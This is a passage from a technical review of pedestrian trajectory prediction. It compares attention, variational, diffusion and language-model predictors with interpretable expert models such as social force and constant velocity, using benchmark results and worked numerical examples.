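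Suppose a pedestrian has three neighbours: a runner coming towards them from far away, a friend walking alongside and a bystander. Vemula and colleagues used d = 64, so the factor m/√d is 3/8. With illustrative values for the products:

| Neighbour | Product of the lists | s | exp(s) | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, far ahead | 6 | 2.25 | 9.49 | 0.75 |
| Friend alongside | 2 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.17 |
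| Bystander | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The runner has the most influence on the forecast, whereas a small grid would have left them out. But the scores are only relative, so if all three neighbours were irrelevant bystanders, each would still get a third. Because of the factor m, adding three more bystanders would also raise the runner's score from 0.75 to 0.91, although nothing about the runner has changed.

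Social Attention had a lower ADE than Social LSTM in all five scenes, averaging 0.30 m against 0.37 m. The gain was largest in the hotel scene, where many people stand still. The ranking is probably more reliable than the figures, since some of the final errors in the same table are too large to be consistent with the averages. Vemula and colleagues also found several individual attention scores that were plainly wrong. In some cases the network gave a high score to a distant or stationary person and ignored someone close by who mattered more. They did not find out why, and researchers disagree about whether attention scores explain a forecast at all.

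*Social GAN* (2018) also removed the grid, but by pooling everyone's hidden states together with their relative positions. Attention has remained in wider use than this pooling. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, consist largely of attention layers, and trajectory predictors such as AgentFormer apply attention across time steps as well as people.

It is less clear how much modelling interactions improves these predictions. *TSCA-Net* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which removing the interaction features from leading models left them about as accurate as before. In its own tests on ETH/UCY, adding a social interaction module to the otherwise complete network changed only one of ten error scores, by a centimetre.

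### Producing several futures

The single-path model in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) averages over possible futures, so at sharp turns it gets the initial direction right but rounds off the turn.

Variational models produce separate futures by adding a short random code, z, to the input. Each value of z should correspond to a different way for the scene to continue, such as crossing or staying on the pavement. During training, one part of the network reads the observed path X and the true future Y and proposes a distribution q for the code. A second part proposes a distribution p from the past alone, and a decoder turns the past and the code into a path. The penalty has two terms:

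−log p(Y | X, z) + KL(q(z | X, Y) ‖ p(z | X))

The first term is small if the decoder gives the true future a high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of the code are. Without this term, the code could contain the true future itself, and the decoder would fail on the road, where only the past is available. To make a forecast, the program draws several codes from p and decodes each into a path. Trajectron++ works this way.

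Diffusion models start from noise. In training, the program takes a true future path y₀ and mixes in random numbers ε:

y_m = α_m · y₀ + σ_m · ε

As the step number m rises, α shrinks and σ grows until only noise is left. The network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy path and the pedestrian's past movement. Suppose the true position is 2.0 m ahead, α is 0.8, σ is 0.6 and the random number is −0.5. The noisy position is 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 m. If the network correctly estimates −0.5, the program can recover the true position, (1.3 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 2.0 m.

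The program makes a forecast by starting with pure noise and removing a little at each step. Different starting noise leads to different paths. *Stochastic Trajectory Prediction via Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion* (2022), an early use of the method for pedestrians, describes the noise removal as narrowing all walkable areas down to one path.

The repeated steps take time. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested a diffusion model on ETH/UCY. With 50 steps, the model had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.26 m but needed about 530 times as much computation as a single-pass model. With 5 steps, its error rose to 2.52 m. It was a lightly tuned baseline, and networks designed for few steps do much better.

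Measuring uncertainty is another difficulty. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion²* that variational and diffusion models provide no formula for the uncertainty of their forecasts, so users have to estimate it by drawing many samples. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DD-MDN* by using a few diffusion steps to produce the parameters of a mixture of bell curves, from which the probabilities can be calculated directly.

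They then checked whether the probabilities were right. If a region has a stated probability of 68%, a pedestrian should turn up inside it in 68% of cases. On inD, their reliability score was 98.3%, where 100% is perfect, compared with 85.8% for AgentFormer. They found that models built mainly for accuracy tend to be overconfident, which may matter more for a planner than a few centimetres of error.

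### Current models and their results

Most leading predictors of 2025 and 2026 combine attention with diffusion or flow matching, a related method that can turn noise into a path in a single step. A newer group uses language models. The table gives best-of-20 results on ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD). SDD contains aerial footage of a university campus, and researchers measure prediction errors on it in pixels.

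| Model | Method | ETH/UCY, ADE / FDE (m) | SDD, ADE / FDE (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | Random input, trained against a second network | 0.53 / 1.04 | 13.6 / 24.6 |
| Trajectron++ | Variational | 0.31 / 0.52 | 11.4 / 20.1 |
| LED | Diffusion | 0.21 / 0.33 | 8.5 / 11.7 |
| MoFlow | Flow matching | 0.20 / 0.32 | 7.5 / 12.0 |
| DD-MDN | Diffusion with probabilities | 0.19 / 0.31 | 7.2 / 11.8 |
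| LMTraj-SUP | Language model | 0.22 / 0.32 | 7.8 / 10.1 |
| MoRE | Language model with numerical feedback | 0.20 / 0.29 | 6.4 / 9.5 |
| TSCA-Net | Map of likely destinations | 0.13 / 0.20 | 7.0 / 10.4 |

The DD-MDN and TSCA-Net rows come from those models' developers, and the other rows come from *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, 2026).

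Hetzel and colleagues write that progress on ETH/UCY has reached a plateau since 2023, and most of the results in the table support this. TSCA-Net is less of an exception than it looks, because its errors in the five separate scenes average 0.14 and 0.22 m, slightly worse than the averages that Rahman and colleagues report and close to the 0.15 and 0.23 m of its direct predecessor. Reported errors for older models also differ between papers. Rahman and colleagues list Trajectron++ with an ADE of 0.19 m, while Lee and colleagues and Hetzel and colleagues list 0.31 m. That discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between recent models.

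Progress has been clearer on inD, where DD-MDN reached 0.20 / 0.36 m, compared with 0.37 / 0.59 m for the best earlier result in the DD-MDN paper's comparison. However, DD-MDN represents vehicles only as part of a map of places where people cannot walk, and has no separate track for an approaching car.

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, the car may have only two observations instead of eight. Luo and colleagues use one diffusion model to reconstruct the unseen past and a second to predict the future from there. Hetzel and colleagues instead train a single network on tracks of varying length. Its ADE on ETH/UCY is 0.20 m with two observations and 0.19 m with eight. The small difference suggests that most of the useful information in a track is the current position and velocity.

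Language-based predictors write coordinates as text and forecast a path by continuing it. LMTraj also trains on questions about where people are heading, who belongs to which group and whether anyone will collide. Training on trajectories is still essential. LMTraj-ZERO, which prompts a general language model without this training, has an ADE of 0.39 m on ETH/UCY.

A weakness of the approach is that ordinary language training only rewards the right next piece of text. If the true coordinate is 3.0, an answer of 2.9 can count as just as wrong as 7.0. Lee and colleagues corrected this in MoRE. They let five existing numerical predictors make their own forecasts and rewarded the language model for paths close to the recorded one and to those forecasts:

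reward = −(squared error against the true path) + 0.5 · (μ − 0.05 · σ)

Here μ is the average agreement with the five predictors, measured as negative squared error, and σ is how much that agreement varies between them. Lee and colleagues call the predictors experts, but they are all neural networks, not expert models in the white-box sense. The extra training used only the 1% of examples the language model was least certain about, and 82% of these contained non-linear motion, such as curves. Ordinary further training on the same examples did not help, but training with the rewards did, and it also reduced the collision rate from 2.54% to 2.11%. A forecast takes 18.3 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so language models are no longer obviously too slow for the task.

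### What exactly is opaque?

People can inspect much of a neural predictor. In Social LSTM, anyone can read the input positions, the rule for adding up hidden states, the five output numbers, the penalty used in training and every weight, and can repeat the calculation.

The hidden state is the opaque part. None of its 128 numbers stands for speed, destination or caution, and training does not require any of them to. Shuffling the numbers along with their matching weights would leave every forecast unchanged, so the seventeenth number in one trained copy has no fixed counterpart in another. *Predicting Human Trajectories by Learning and Matching Patterns* (2021) doubts that such numbers can be given a physical meaning, and argues that pooling therefore lacks a clear justification. In an image network, pooling picks out the strongest sign of some visual pattern, but nobody can say what the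 sum or maximum of several pedestrians' hidden states represents.

This matters most when a forecast is wrong. If a social force model misses a pedestrian's turn into the road, an engineer can trace the mistake to the destination assumed in the driving force. In Social LSTM, the same mistake arises from the hidden state and thousands of weights together. When the model predicted that people would slow down too early, Alahi and colleagues suggested that it was avoiding a possible collision with the person ahead. That is plausible, but they couldn't check it against a collision-avoidance term because the network has none. With no single parameter to correct, the engineer has to retrain the network, which may change its forecasts in other situations.

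Language models still have this problem. LMTraj can answer a question about a pedestrian's destination in words, but it still computes the coordinates from hidden numbers, and it may use a different calculation for each answer.

### Making a network legible without an expert model

Some researchers try to make part of the network interpretable while still learning everything from data. Shi's network sorts every interaction between two pedestrians into one of three modes, using their relative position and velocity. Nobody labels the modes in advance. An extra term in the training penalty trains the network to represent interactions in the same mode with similar numbers and those in different modes with different numbers.

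Shi then interpreted the modes by counting how often each occurred in four typical situations. Mode 3 was most common when two people approached each other at close range, and Shi calls it aggressive interaction. Mode 2 was concentrated among people walking side by side, which suggests mild interaction. Mode 1 occurred fairly evenly across all four situations, so Shi reads it as little or no interaction. Pairs tended to switch from mode 2 to mode 3 when the neighbour moved in front, came closer and had a higher relative speed, which is roughly what one would expect if the modes captured real behaviour.

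The effect on accuracy is mixed. With one forecast per person, a version with attention but no modes had an ADE of 0.58 m. Adding the modes reduced it to 0.41 m, but adding the term that keeps them distinct raised it to 0.46 m and raised the FDE from 0.78 to 1.10 m. These figures contradict Shi's claim that the term improves accuracy. They fit better with Shi's statement elsewhere in the paper that interpretability inevitably reduces accuracy.

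The modes also describe only one stage of the calculation. A person can see that the network put an encounter in mode 3, but can't easily trace how an LSTM with a 128-number hidden state turns that into a path. Shi chose the names by interpreting the counts, and a network trained on other streets might form modes that need different names.

TSCA-Net, which Rahman and colleagues describe as interpretable, makes the destination visible instead. It first maps how likely each spot in the scene is to be the pedestrian's destination. Then, for each candidate destination, it gives the observation at every past time step a weight between 0 and 1. Finally, an LSTM predicts the path to each destination.

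The map has a clearer meaning than Shi's modes because training compares it directly with where people ended up. If the network forecasts that somebody will stay on the pavement and they cross, an engineer can check whether the map included the far side of the road. This provides some of the insight that the social force model offers, although the engineer still cannot see why the network left the far side out. Rahman and colleagues published example maps alongside the predicted paths, but their experiments measured only accuracy, not whether the maps or the time-step weights help anyone understand a forecast or catch a bad one.

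## Are interpretable models less accurate?

Shi's view that interpretability inevitably reduces accuracy is common in machine learning. A model that people can follow has to be small or restricted in form, so one would expect it to miss some patterns that a larger model can represent. As a result, according to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners keep black-box models for their accuracy and construct explanations of the predictions afterwards.

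Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, rather than raw pixels. On such data, she writes, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well if the data is properly prepared. For example, COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

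Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

She also objects that the evidence for the trade-off is poor. A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but it has no units on its axes and no data behind it. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. It is also easy to create an artificial trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until it becomes inaccurate.

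*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But it says there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, which means using very few terms or rules, as expert models of walking tend to do.

Pedestrian tracks fit Rudin's condition fairly well, because the positions and velocities that the car's perception software extracts are structured and meaningful. But most of her examples are yes-or-no predictions, and a path several seconds long may be harder to capture with a few rules.

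### Old expert models against new networks

Many published comparisons set an old interpretable model against a recent network, as in Rudin's example of the 1984 decision tree. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists the 1995 social force model with an ADE of 1.06 m and an FDE of 1.90 m on ETH/UCY. MoFlow, a 2025 network, has 0.20 m and 0.32 m, which makes it look five times as accurate.

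Part of this difference comes from the scoring. MoFlow's score is the best of 20 paths, while a standard social force model produces only one. The constant velocity model is a better comparison because it also produces one path. Its errors in the same table are 0.52 and 1.15 m. It is easier to interpret than the social force model and has half the average error, so interpretability can't be why the social force model is so inaccurate here.

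A constant-acceleration model did even worse, with an error of 1.44 m, and a model with a constant rate of turning had an error of 0.84 m. A pedestrian who is speeding up or turning at the last observation usually doesn't keep doing so for 4.8 seconds. The added acceleration and turning terms were easy to understand but made the forecasts worse.

### Two models in shared spaces

Cheng and colleagues compared GSFM, the expert model that combines social forces with a game, more fairly with LSTM-DBSCAN, a neural network of their own. Both models were given six half-second steps of each road user's path and had to predict at least six more. The researchers selected 89 scenes in which pedestrians and vehicles interact for testing, 67 from HBS and 22 from DUT, and used the remaining recordings to calibrate GSFM and train the network.

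On HBS the network was more accurate for about the first 25 steps, or 12.5 seconds, but its errors grew faster than GSFM's, and GSFM was better after that. On DUT the network was better on every measure. The DUT scenes end at around 20 steps, however, before GSFM overtook the network on HBS, so the two datasets don't necessarily favour different models. A car that needs a forecast of 3 to 5 seconds would use only the first 6 to 10 steps, where the network was ahead on both datasets. Cheng and colleagues published the results as curves without numerical values, so it is hard to say how large its lead was.

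The network's faster decline may come from feeding its own predictions back in as inputs, which lets errors accumulate, while GSFM keeps steering towards a fixed goal. GSFM also did better when people kept a constant heading, and worse when they turned.

In one HBS scene, both models predicted that two pedestrians would cross ahead of an approaching car, but the network predicted a path for the car that nearly hit them. GSFM has an explicit rule that makes a car brake for people who have already stepped out. The network learned to avoid collisions only from examples, and nothing in it rules out a collision. Average displacement error would barely reflect this difference, because placing a car a metre or two too far forward adds little to an average over many scenes.

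Neither model performed well when a car approached a large crowd in DUT. GSFM predicted that the car would slow down and some of the pedestrians would speed up, while the network predicted an infeasible path for the car and had the pedestrians swerving around it.

The comparison is not a clear-cut one between white box and black box, because Cheng and colleagues gave the network an input they had designed by hand. This input is a collision probability for each neighbour, calculated with a formula modelled on the repulsive force. The probability rises exponentially as two road users approach each other, and the formula includes egg-shaped safety buffers around pedestrians and cars.

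A second hand-made component identifies people who are walking together. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, puts people in the same cluster if the gaps between them are at most a metre. If two people share a cluster for more than 90% of the observed steps, the program treats them as companions and sets the collision probability between them to zero. Otherwise, friends walking side by side would look as if they were about to collide.

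So the more accurate model contained expert knowledge about repulsion and groups in its hand-designed input. Cheng and colleagues did not test the network without that input, so the experiment can't show how much of its accuracy advantage came from learning and how much from the input.

### The same cues and the same training

*Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models* (Pool, Kooij and Gavrila, 2021) makes a more controlled comparison, although it studies cyclists, not pedestrians. A cyclist approaches an intersection with a car behind and may turn left in front of it. The task is to predict the cyclist's position one second ahead. Both models received the cyclist's positions and three cues: the distance to the intersection, the time until the car would overtake, and a score for whether the cyclist's arm was raised.

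The white-box model was a dynamic Bayesian network, which keeps track of the probabilities of several named conditions and updates them at each time step. Despite its name, it is not a neural network. The conditions here are whether the arm is up, whether it has been up earlier, whether the cyclist is at the intersection, whether the situation is critical, and whether the cyclist is going straight or turning. Tables give the probability of switching from one condition to another. Going straight and turning each have a linear equation of motion:

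next state = A · current state + noise

The state contains the cyclist's position and velocity, and A is a table of numbers. In its simplest form, A moves the cyclist forward at the current velocity. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to going straight and 0.3 to turning left at 45°. After one second, going straight puts the cyclist 5.0 m ahead, and turning puts the cyclist 3.5 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left. The average forecast is 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 3.5 ≈ 4.6 m ahead and 0.3 × 3.5 ≈ 1.1 m to the left. An engineer who finds this forecast odd can look up the 0.3 and the conditions that produced it.

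The black-box model was a recurrent network with a hidden state of 32 numbers, similar to an LSTM but with fewer weights. It turned the hidden state into a single bell-shaped distribution over the cyclist's future position.

Researchers had previously set the Bayesian network's parameters separately, by labelling the conditions in every frame by hand and counting how often they changed. Pool and colleagues instead adjusted the parameters together to raise the log-likelihood of the forecasts, using the same method as for the recurrent network. They held some parameters fixed so that each quantity kept its meaning. For example, they did not adjust the rule that once an arm has been up, it stays recorded as having been up.

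| Model | Log-likelihood | Average error | Error when turning | Error when going straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network before optimisation | −1.53 | – | 64 cm | 25 cm |
| Bayesian network after optimisation | −0.12 | 33 cm | 39 cm | 23 cm |
| Recurrent network | 0.81 | 33 cm | 34 cm | 31 cm |

The two optimised models have the same average error, but the recurrent network has a much better log-likelihood. This is possible because the distance error measures only how far the centre of the forecast is from the cyclist, while the log-likelihood also depends on how widely the forecast spreads its probability. For a circular Gaussian forecast, the log-likelihood is given by the formula for Social LSTM's training loss with the sign reversed. Suppose two such forecasts both miss by 0.33 m. The one with a spread of 0.25 m scores 0.93 − 0.87 = 0.06, while the one with a spread of 0.5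 m scores −0.45 − 0.22 = −0.67 because it spreads its probability more widely than it needs to.

Pool and colleagues found much the same. The Bayesian network has only one linear equation for turning, but cyclists turn with many different radii, so its forecasts have a larger spread. This lowers its score even when the centre of the forecast is good. The linear equation for going straight fits well, and the Bayesian network was 8 cm more accurate than the recurrent network for cyclists going straight.

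A needlessly wide forecast causes problems in traffic. Suppose a forecast is centred 1 m to the side of the strip the car is about to drive through. With a spread of 0.25 m, the probability that the person will be in that strip is about 0.003%. With a spread of 0.5 m, it is 2.3%, which might be enough to make a cautious car brake.

The recurrent network also made better use of the cues. Both models' scores dipped as a turn approached, but the recurrent network's scores recovered about 10 frames (0.6 seconds) earlier. The cues therefore contained information about the coming turn that the Bayesian network's tables did not capture.

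Tuning mattered just as much for the recurrent network. During training, Pool and colleagues reset its hidden state at random moments so that it could not recognise a track from its first few positions. Without these resets, its log-likelihood fell from 0.81 to −0.61, which would have made the interpretable model more accurate. With the resets but without rescaling the inputs to a common range, it fell to −5.85.

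Hand labelling was largely unnecessary for the Bayesian network. Optimising it from rough expert guesses, such as a speed of 18 km/h, gave a log-likelihood of −0.20 and an average error of 31 cm, slightly below the recurrent network's. However, differences of a couple of centimetres mean little in a dataset of only 51 tracks. The tracks were also staged. The cyclist was told whether to raise an arm and turn, and no other traffic was nearby.

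### Can networks beat constant velocity?

The constant velocity model is about as interpretable as a predictor can be. It takes the pedestrian's last displacement and repeats it:

predicted position after k steps = last position + k · (last position − previous position)

The constant velocity model assumes that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. It has no parameters to calibrate and ignores other people. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested it on the ETH/UCY datasets. It had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 m and a final displacement error (FDE) of 0.83 m, lower than two leading networks of the time, RED (0.44 and 0.91 m) and SR-LSTM (0.45 and 0.94 m).

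To compare it with networks that produce 20 paths, they added random changes of direction with a standard deviation of 25°. The best of its 20 paths then had an ADE of 0.28 m, against 0.32 m for Social GAN. Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes, but its larger errors in the other two, ETH and Hotel, made its average worse.

Schöller and colleagues traced part of the networks' poor performance to the direction in which people walked. In the Hotel scene most people walk up or down the image, while in the other scenes most walk across it. A simple network trained on the other scenes had an ADE of 1.59 m on Hotel. Giving it displacements instead of absolute positions reduced this to 0.45 m, and randomly rotating the training paths reduced it to 0.30 m, close to constant velocity's 0.27 m. Most of the network's extra error therefore came from how it was trained.

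The networks were also no more accurate when they received more than the latest displacement. Their average errors were 0.40 and 0.41 m with that displacement alone, and 0.41 and 0.42 m with the full history. Adding the past paths of the 12 nearest neighbours raised the errors to 0.45 and 0.47 m. Even adding the neighbours' true future paths did not reduce the average error. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions have little effect on most paths or are too complex to predict. However, these networks were simple, and a better design might have made more use of the extra information.

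Uhlemann and colleagues' five networks were also less accurate than constant velocity when predicting a single path, and they attributed much of the difference to people standing still. The networks tended to predict that these people would walk off, while constant velocity correctly predicted that they would stay in place. Every model, including constant velocity, failed in their example of a pedestrian changing between standing and walking. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is such a case, so constant velocity's good average accuracy doesn't make it a safe predictor for a car.

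Networks from 2025 clearly outperform constant velocity on best-of-20 scores. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, constant velocity with random directions has errors of 0.47 and 1.02 m, more than twice MoFlow's. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a steady improvement on the same kind of score, from simple heuristics to deep networks and language models. Constant velocity does worse partly because its 20 paths differ in direction but not in speed, so none of them covers a pedestrian who slows down or stops.

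There is less evidence about single-path forecasts, because papers on most leading networks report only best-of-20 scores. The network in *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had average errors of 0.58 and 1.18 m across the five scenes, no better than the 0.52 and 1.14 m that Uhlemann and colleagues measured for constant velocity. Shi's 2026 network did better, with an ADE of 0.41 m for one forecast per person, although the data may have been prepared differently for the two tests.

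*Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* reports errors of 0.29 and 0.51 m, supposedly with a single prediction. This would be a large improvement, but one of the paper's figures shows the "best" of several sampled paths, and the score it gives for a rival network is the same as that network's best-of-20 score in Zhao and colleagues' table. The result is therefore weak evidence that single-path forecasts have improved so much.

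Reported errors for the same model differ between papers often enough to affect comparisons. Constant velocity has an ADE of 0.39 m in Schöller and colleagues' test and 0.52 m in the later ones, mostly because of the ETH scene. Schöller and colleagues also included tracks with as few as two future steps, which are easier to predict. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026), which still uses constant velocity as a baseline, lists Trajectron++'s scores after a bug in its original evaluation was fixed. The bug probably explains why that network's reported errors differ between papers.

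The evidence from traffic data is clearer. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) predicted single six-second paths for pedestrians in the Argoverse 2 dataset. Three existing networks all beat a constant-velocity model, and their own small network, Snapshot, beat it by a wider margin.

| Test | Paths scored | Constant velocity, ADE / FDE (m) | Best network, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
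| ETH/UCY, Schöller and colleagues | One | 0.39 / 0.83 | RED, 0.44 / 0.91 |
| ETH/UCY, Uhlemann and colleagues (2023) | One | 0.52 / 1.14 | Trajectron++, 0.56 / 1.16 |
| ETH/UCY, Zhao and colleagues | Best of 20 | 0.47 / 1.02 | MoFlow, 0.20 / 0.32 |
| Argoverse 2, Uhlemann and colleagues (2024) | One | 0.72 / 1.67 | Snapshot, 0.61 / 1.36 |

On a larger test set of almost 127,000 samples from the same recordings, Snapshot had an ADE of 0.57 m and the constant-velocity model 0.79 m. Snapshot receives a map of lanes and crosswalks, and without it the ADE rose by 8 cm. Removing the other road users from the input added only about 2 cm. So a good part of the network's advantage came from information that the constant-velocity model doesn't use but an expert model could.

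Measurement noise may explain another part of the accuracy gap. Argoverse 2 was recorded from moving vehicles at 10 steps per second. If a model calculates velocity from the last two positions, an error of 2 cm between them becomes 0.2 m/s, and the forecast is off by 1.2 m after six seconds. A network can learn to smooth out such errors, but a Kalman filter can also reduce them. It is a standard, interpretable method that weighs each new measurement against the expected movement.

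*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that a plain constant-velocity model had a typical error of 2.63 m after two seconds when positions were estimated from a camera in one of the ETH/UCY scenes. Adding a Kalman filter reduced the error to 1.46 m. With the dataset's annotated positions, the constant-velocity model's error was only 0.39 m, so most of the error came from the measurements rather than the assumption that people walk at constant velocity.

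Assuming constant velocity becomes a bigger problem over longer prediction times. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes constant velocity as a solid baseline for up to one second, but one that diverges on curved paths.

### How much of the gap comes from interpretability?

In Pool and colleagues' experiment, the Bayesian network's log-likelihood was 2.34 below the recurrent network's before optimisation. Better tuning closed 1.41 of this gap, or 60%, without changing what any quantity in the model meant. Pool and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 0.93 to overly simple equations for turning. Separate equations for tight and wide turns would be just as readable. The researchers suggest richer dynamics of this kind but did not test them. The 0.93 is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost to interpretability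 in this experiment.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much a readable model can improve on pedestrian data when it is better designed. Their system, TrajEvo, uses a language model to write short prediction programs, starting from a constant-velocity model. The system scores each program on recorded paths, and the language model combines and revises the better ones. The finished program runs without the language model, and a person can read its code.

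The program for one shopping-street scene produces its 20 paths in four ways. Ten continue the pedestrian's recent average velocity with some random variation, and five add rotations to cover curved paths. Three steer away from the recent paths of nearby people, and in the last two the pedestrian slows down sharply.

Across ETH/UCY, TrajEvo's programs had a best-of-20 average displacement error of 0.35 m, closing 0.12 m of the 0.27 m gap between a constant-velocity baseline with random directions and MoFlow. But about three quarters of the improvement came from the ETH scene. In the crowded university scene, their error was 0.51 m, compared with 0.53 m for constant velocity and 0.23 m for MoFlow.

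This scene is better evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy, because a search designed to find good readable programs made almost no progress there. However, each run lasted only about five minutes. Replacing the language model with five others available in 2025 changed the overall result very little, but nobody has shown what a longer search with a current model would find.

A readable model would probably need many more rules to match MoFlow's accuracy in a crowd, making it less sparse. The later version of GSFM's game already has more than twice as many payoff parameters as the earlier one. Each added rule may be clear by itself, but as rules accumulate, it becomes harder for a person to work out what they predict together for one pedestrian at the kerb.

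## What happens when an expert model's output is fed into a neural network?

A designer who wants more accuracy from an expert model does not have to keep adding rules to it. Another option is to run the expert model as it stands and pass its output to a neural network. This takes four steps:

1. Run the expert model on the observed scene.
2. Take something it computes, such as the social forces on a pedestrian, the energy of an encounter, a collision risk or a whole forecast path.
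3. Give this to the network together with the pedestrian's observed track.
4. Train the network on recordings, so that its forecasts come close to what people actually did.

Korbmacher and Tordeux distinguish feeding an expert model's output into a neural network from the reverse, in which a network supplies parameters or other parts of an expert model. The first approach is intended to free the network from having to learn from examples alone that people avoid each other, and to let a person still interpret the expert model's contribution.

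The simplest way to use the expert model's output is to add it to the network's inputs. In the earlier example of a pedestrian walking towards somebody 1.5 m ahead, the social force model gave a repulsion of 0.45 m/s². A network could receive the repulsion at each time step, along with the pedestrian's position. LSTM-DBSCAN works this way, with a hand-designed collision probability as the extra input.

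The expert model's output can also condition a generative model, such as a variational or diffusion model, so that every path it samples depends on that output. If a cyclist is approaching, for example, all 20 sampled paths might bend away from the cyclist, but by different amounts.

A third possibility is for the expert model to make a first forecast, which the network corrects:

final forecast = expert forecast + correction

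The network learns the residual, which is the part of the movement that the expert model got wrong, so researchers call this method residual learning. The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses it to predict how an object moves when a robot pushes it. Equations predict where the object will go, and a small network receives that prediction and learns the remaining error. According to the survey, this can improve accuracy where the equations leave something out, and it does not require a specially designed network.

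Designs that feed an expert model's output into a neural network are still rare in work on pedestrians among vehicles. In their review of 64 articles, Golchoubian and colleagues describe only three that combine an expert model with deep learning. One switches between two complete models, and the other two apply physical limits near the end of a network. Most of the evidence on these designs therefore comes from places with few cars or none.

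### A correction of 1.2 metres

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a kerb 5.0 m away. The expert model forecasts 6.0 m of travel over the next four seconds, and the network outputs a correction of −1.2 m:

6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8 m

The expert forecast puts the pedestrian 1.0 m into the road, while the corrected forecast puts them 0.2 m short of it. The network is trained to predict the expert model's error. If the recording shows that the pedestrian walked 4.7 m, the training target is 4.7 − 6.0 = −1.3 m, and the network's correction is off by 0.1 m.

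An engineer can read both the expert forecast and the correction. The correction is 20% of the forecast and lowers the average speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s, which is a believable walking speed. The engineer can also log corrections over thousands of scenes, and if nearly all are negative, the expert model's desired speed is probably too high. An unusually large correction could trigger a warning.

The network's correction doesn't include a reason. The network may have subtracted 1.2 m because a car is coming, because the pedestrian has started to slow down, or because people in the training data walked more slowly than the expert model assumes. The −1.2 m could also be the sum of −2.0 m for the car and +0.8 m for something else. This correction is small, but it determines whether the forecast places the pedestrian in the road.

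*Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) uses the same sum to steer a robot through a crowd. At each time step, a social force model proposes an action, a network adds its own, and the robot carries out the total. The social force model is frozen during training, which helps keep it readable. If training could also adjust the forces, they might drift towards values that complement the network but make no sense by themselves. The system controls a robot and does not forecast pedestrians, so it provides no evidence about prediction accuracy.

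### SocialCVAE

*SocialCVAE* (Xiang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses both a condition and a correction. Its name refers to the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a variational model that takes such a condition. The system runs three stages for every 0.4-second step.

SocialCVAE corrects a coarse forecast that comes from a neural network, not an expert model. An LSTM extrapolates a velocity from the pedestrian's past track, and the program generates alternatives around it, some faster or slower and some turned to either side. An attention layer scores how well each alternative fits the past track, and a small network combines them into one preferred velocity.

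The expert formula enters in the second stage. For each neighbour, the program assumes that the neighbour keeps their current velocity and that the pedestrian takes the preferred one. It calculates the smallest distance d between them during the next step and converts it into an interaction energy:

e = exp(1 − d/d_s)

Here d_s is a scaling factor. Take a scale of 1 m and a pedestrian who is about to walk at 1.5 m/s, with a neighbour 2.0 m ahead:

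| What the neighbour is doing | Smallest distance in the next 0.4 s | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching at 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.00 |
| Standing still | 1.4 m | 0.67 |
| Walking away at 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m | 0.37 |

Like the repulsion in the social force model, the energy falls off exponentially with distance. Because it uses the anticipated distance, it also depends on how both people are moving, but the anticipation covers only one step of 0.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 m in that time. If it is 15 m from a pedestrian standing at the kerb, its energy on this scale is about 0.0002, although it will arrive in about a second. A larger scale would raise that figure but would also give distant bystanders more weight.

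The program then draws the energies on a square map centred on the pedestrian. Each neighbour fills the ground they are about to occupy, a vehicle fills its bounding box, and buildings fill the places where nobody can walk. Training sets one weight for each type of neighbour. A person can see on the map where the formula registers a collision risk and how high it is.

In the third stage, the generator receives the map, the past track and a random code, and outputs a shift that the program adds to the coarse position. Because ordinary network layers compute the shift, a person who can read the map still cannot see how it affects the shift.

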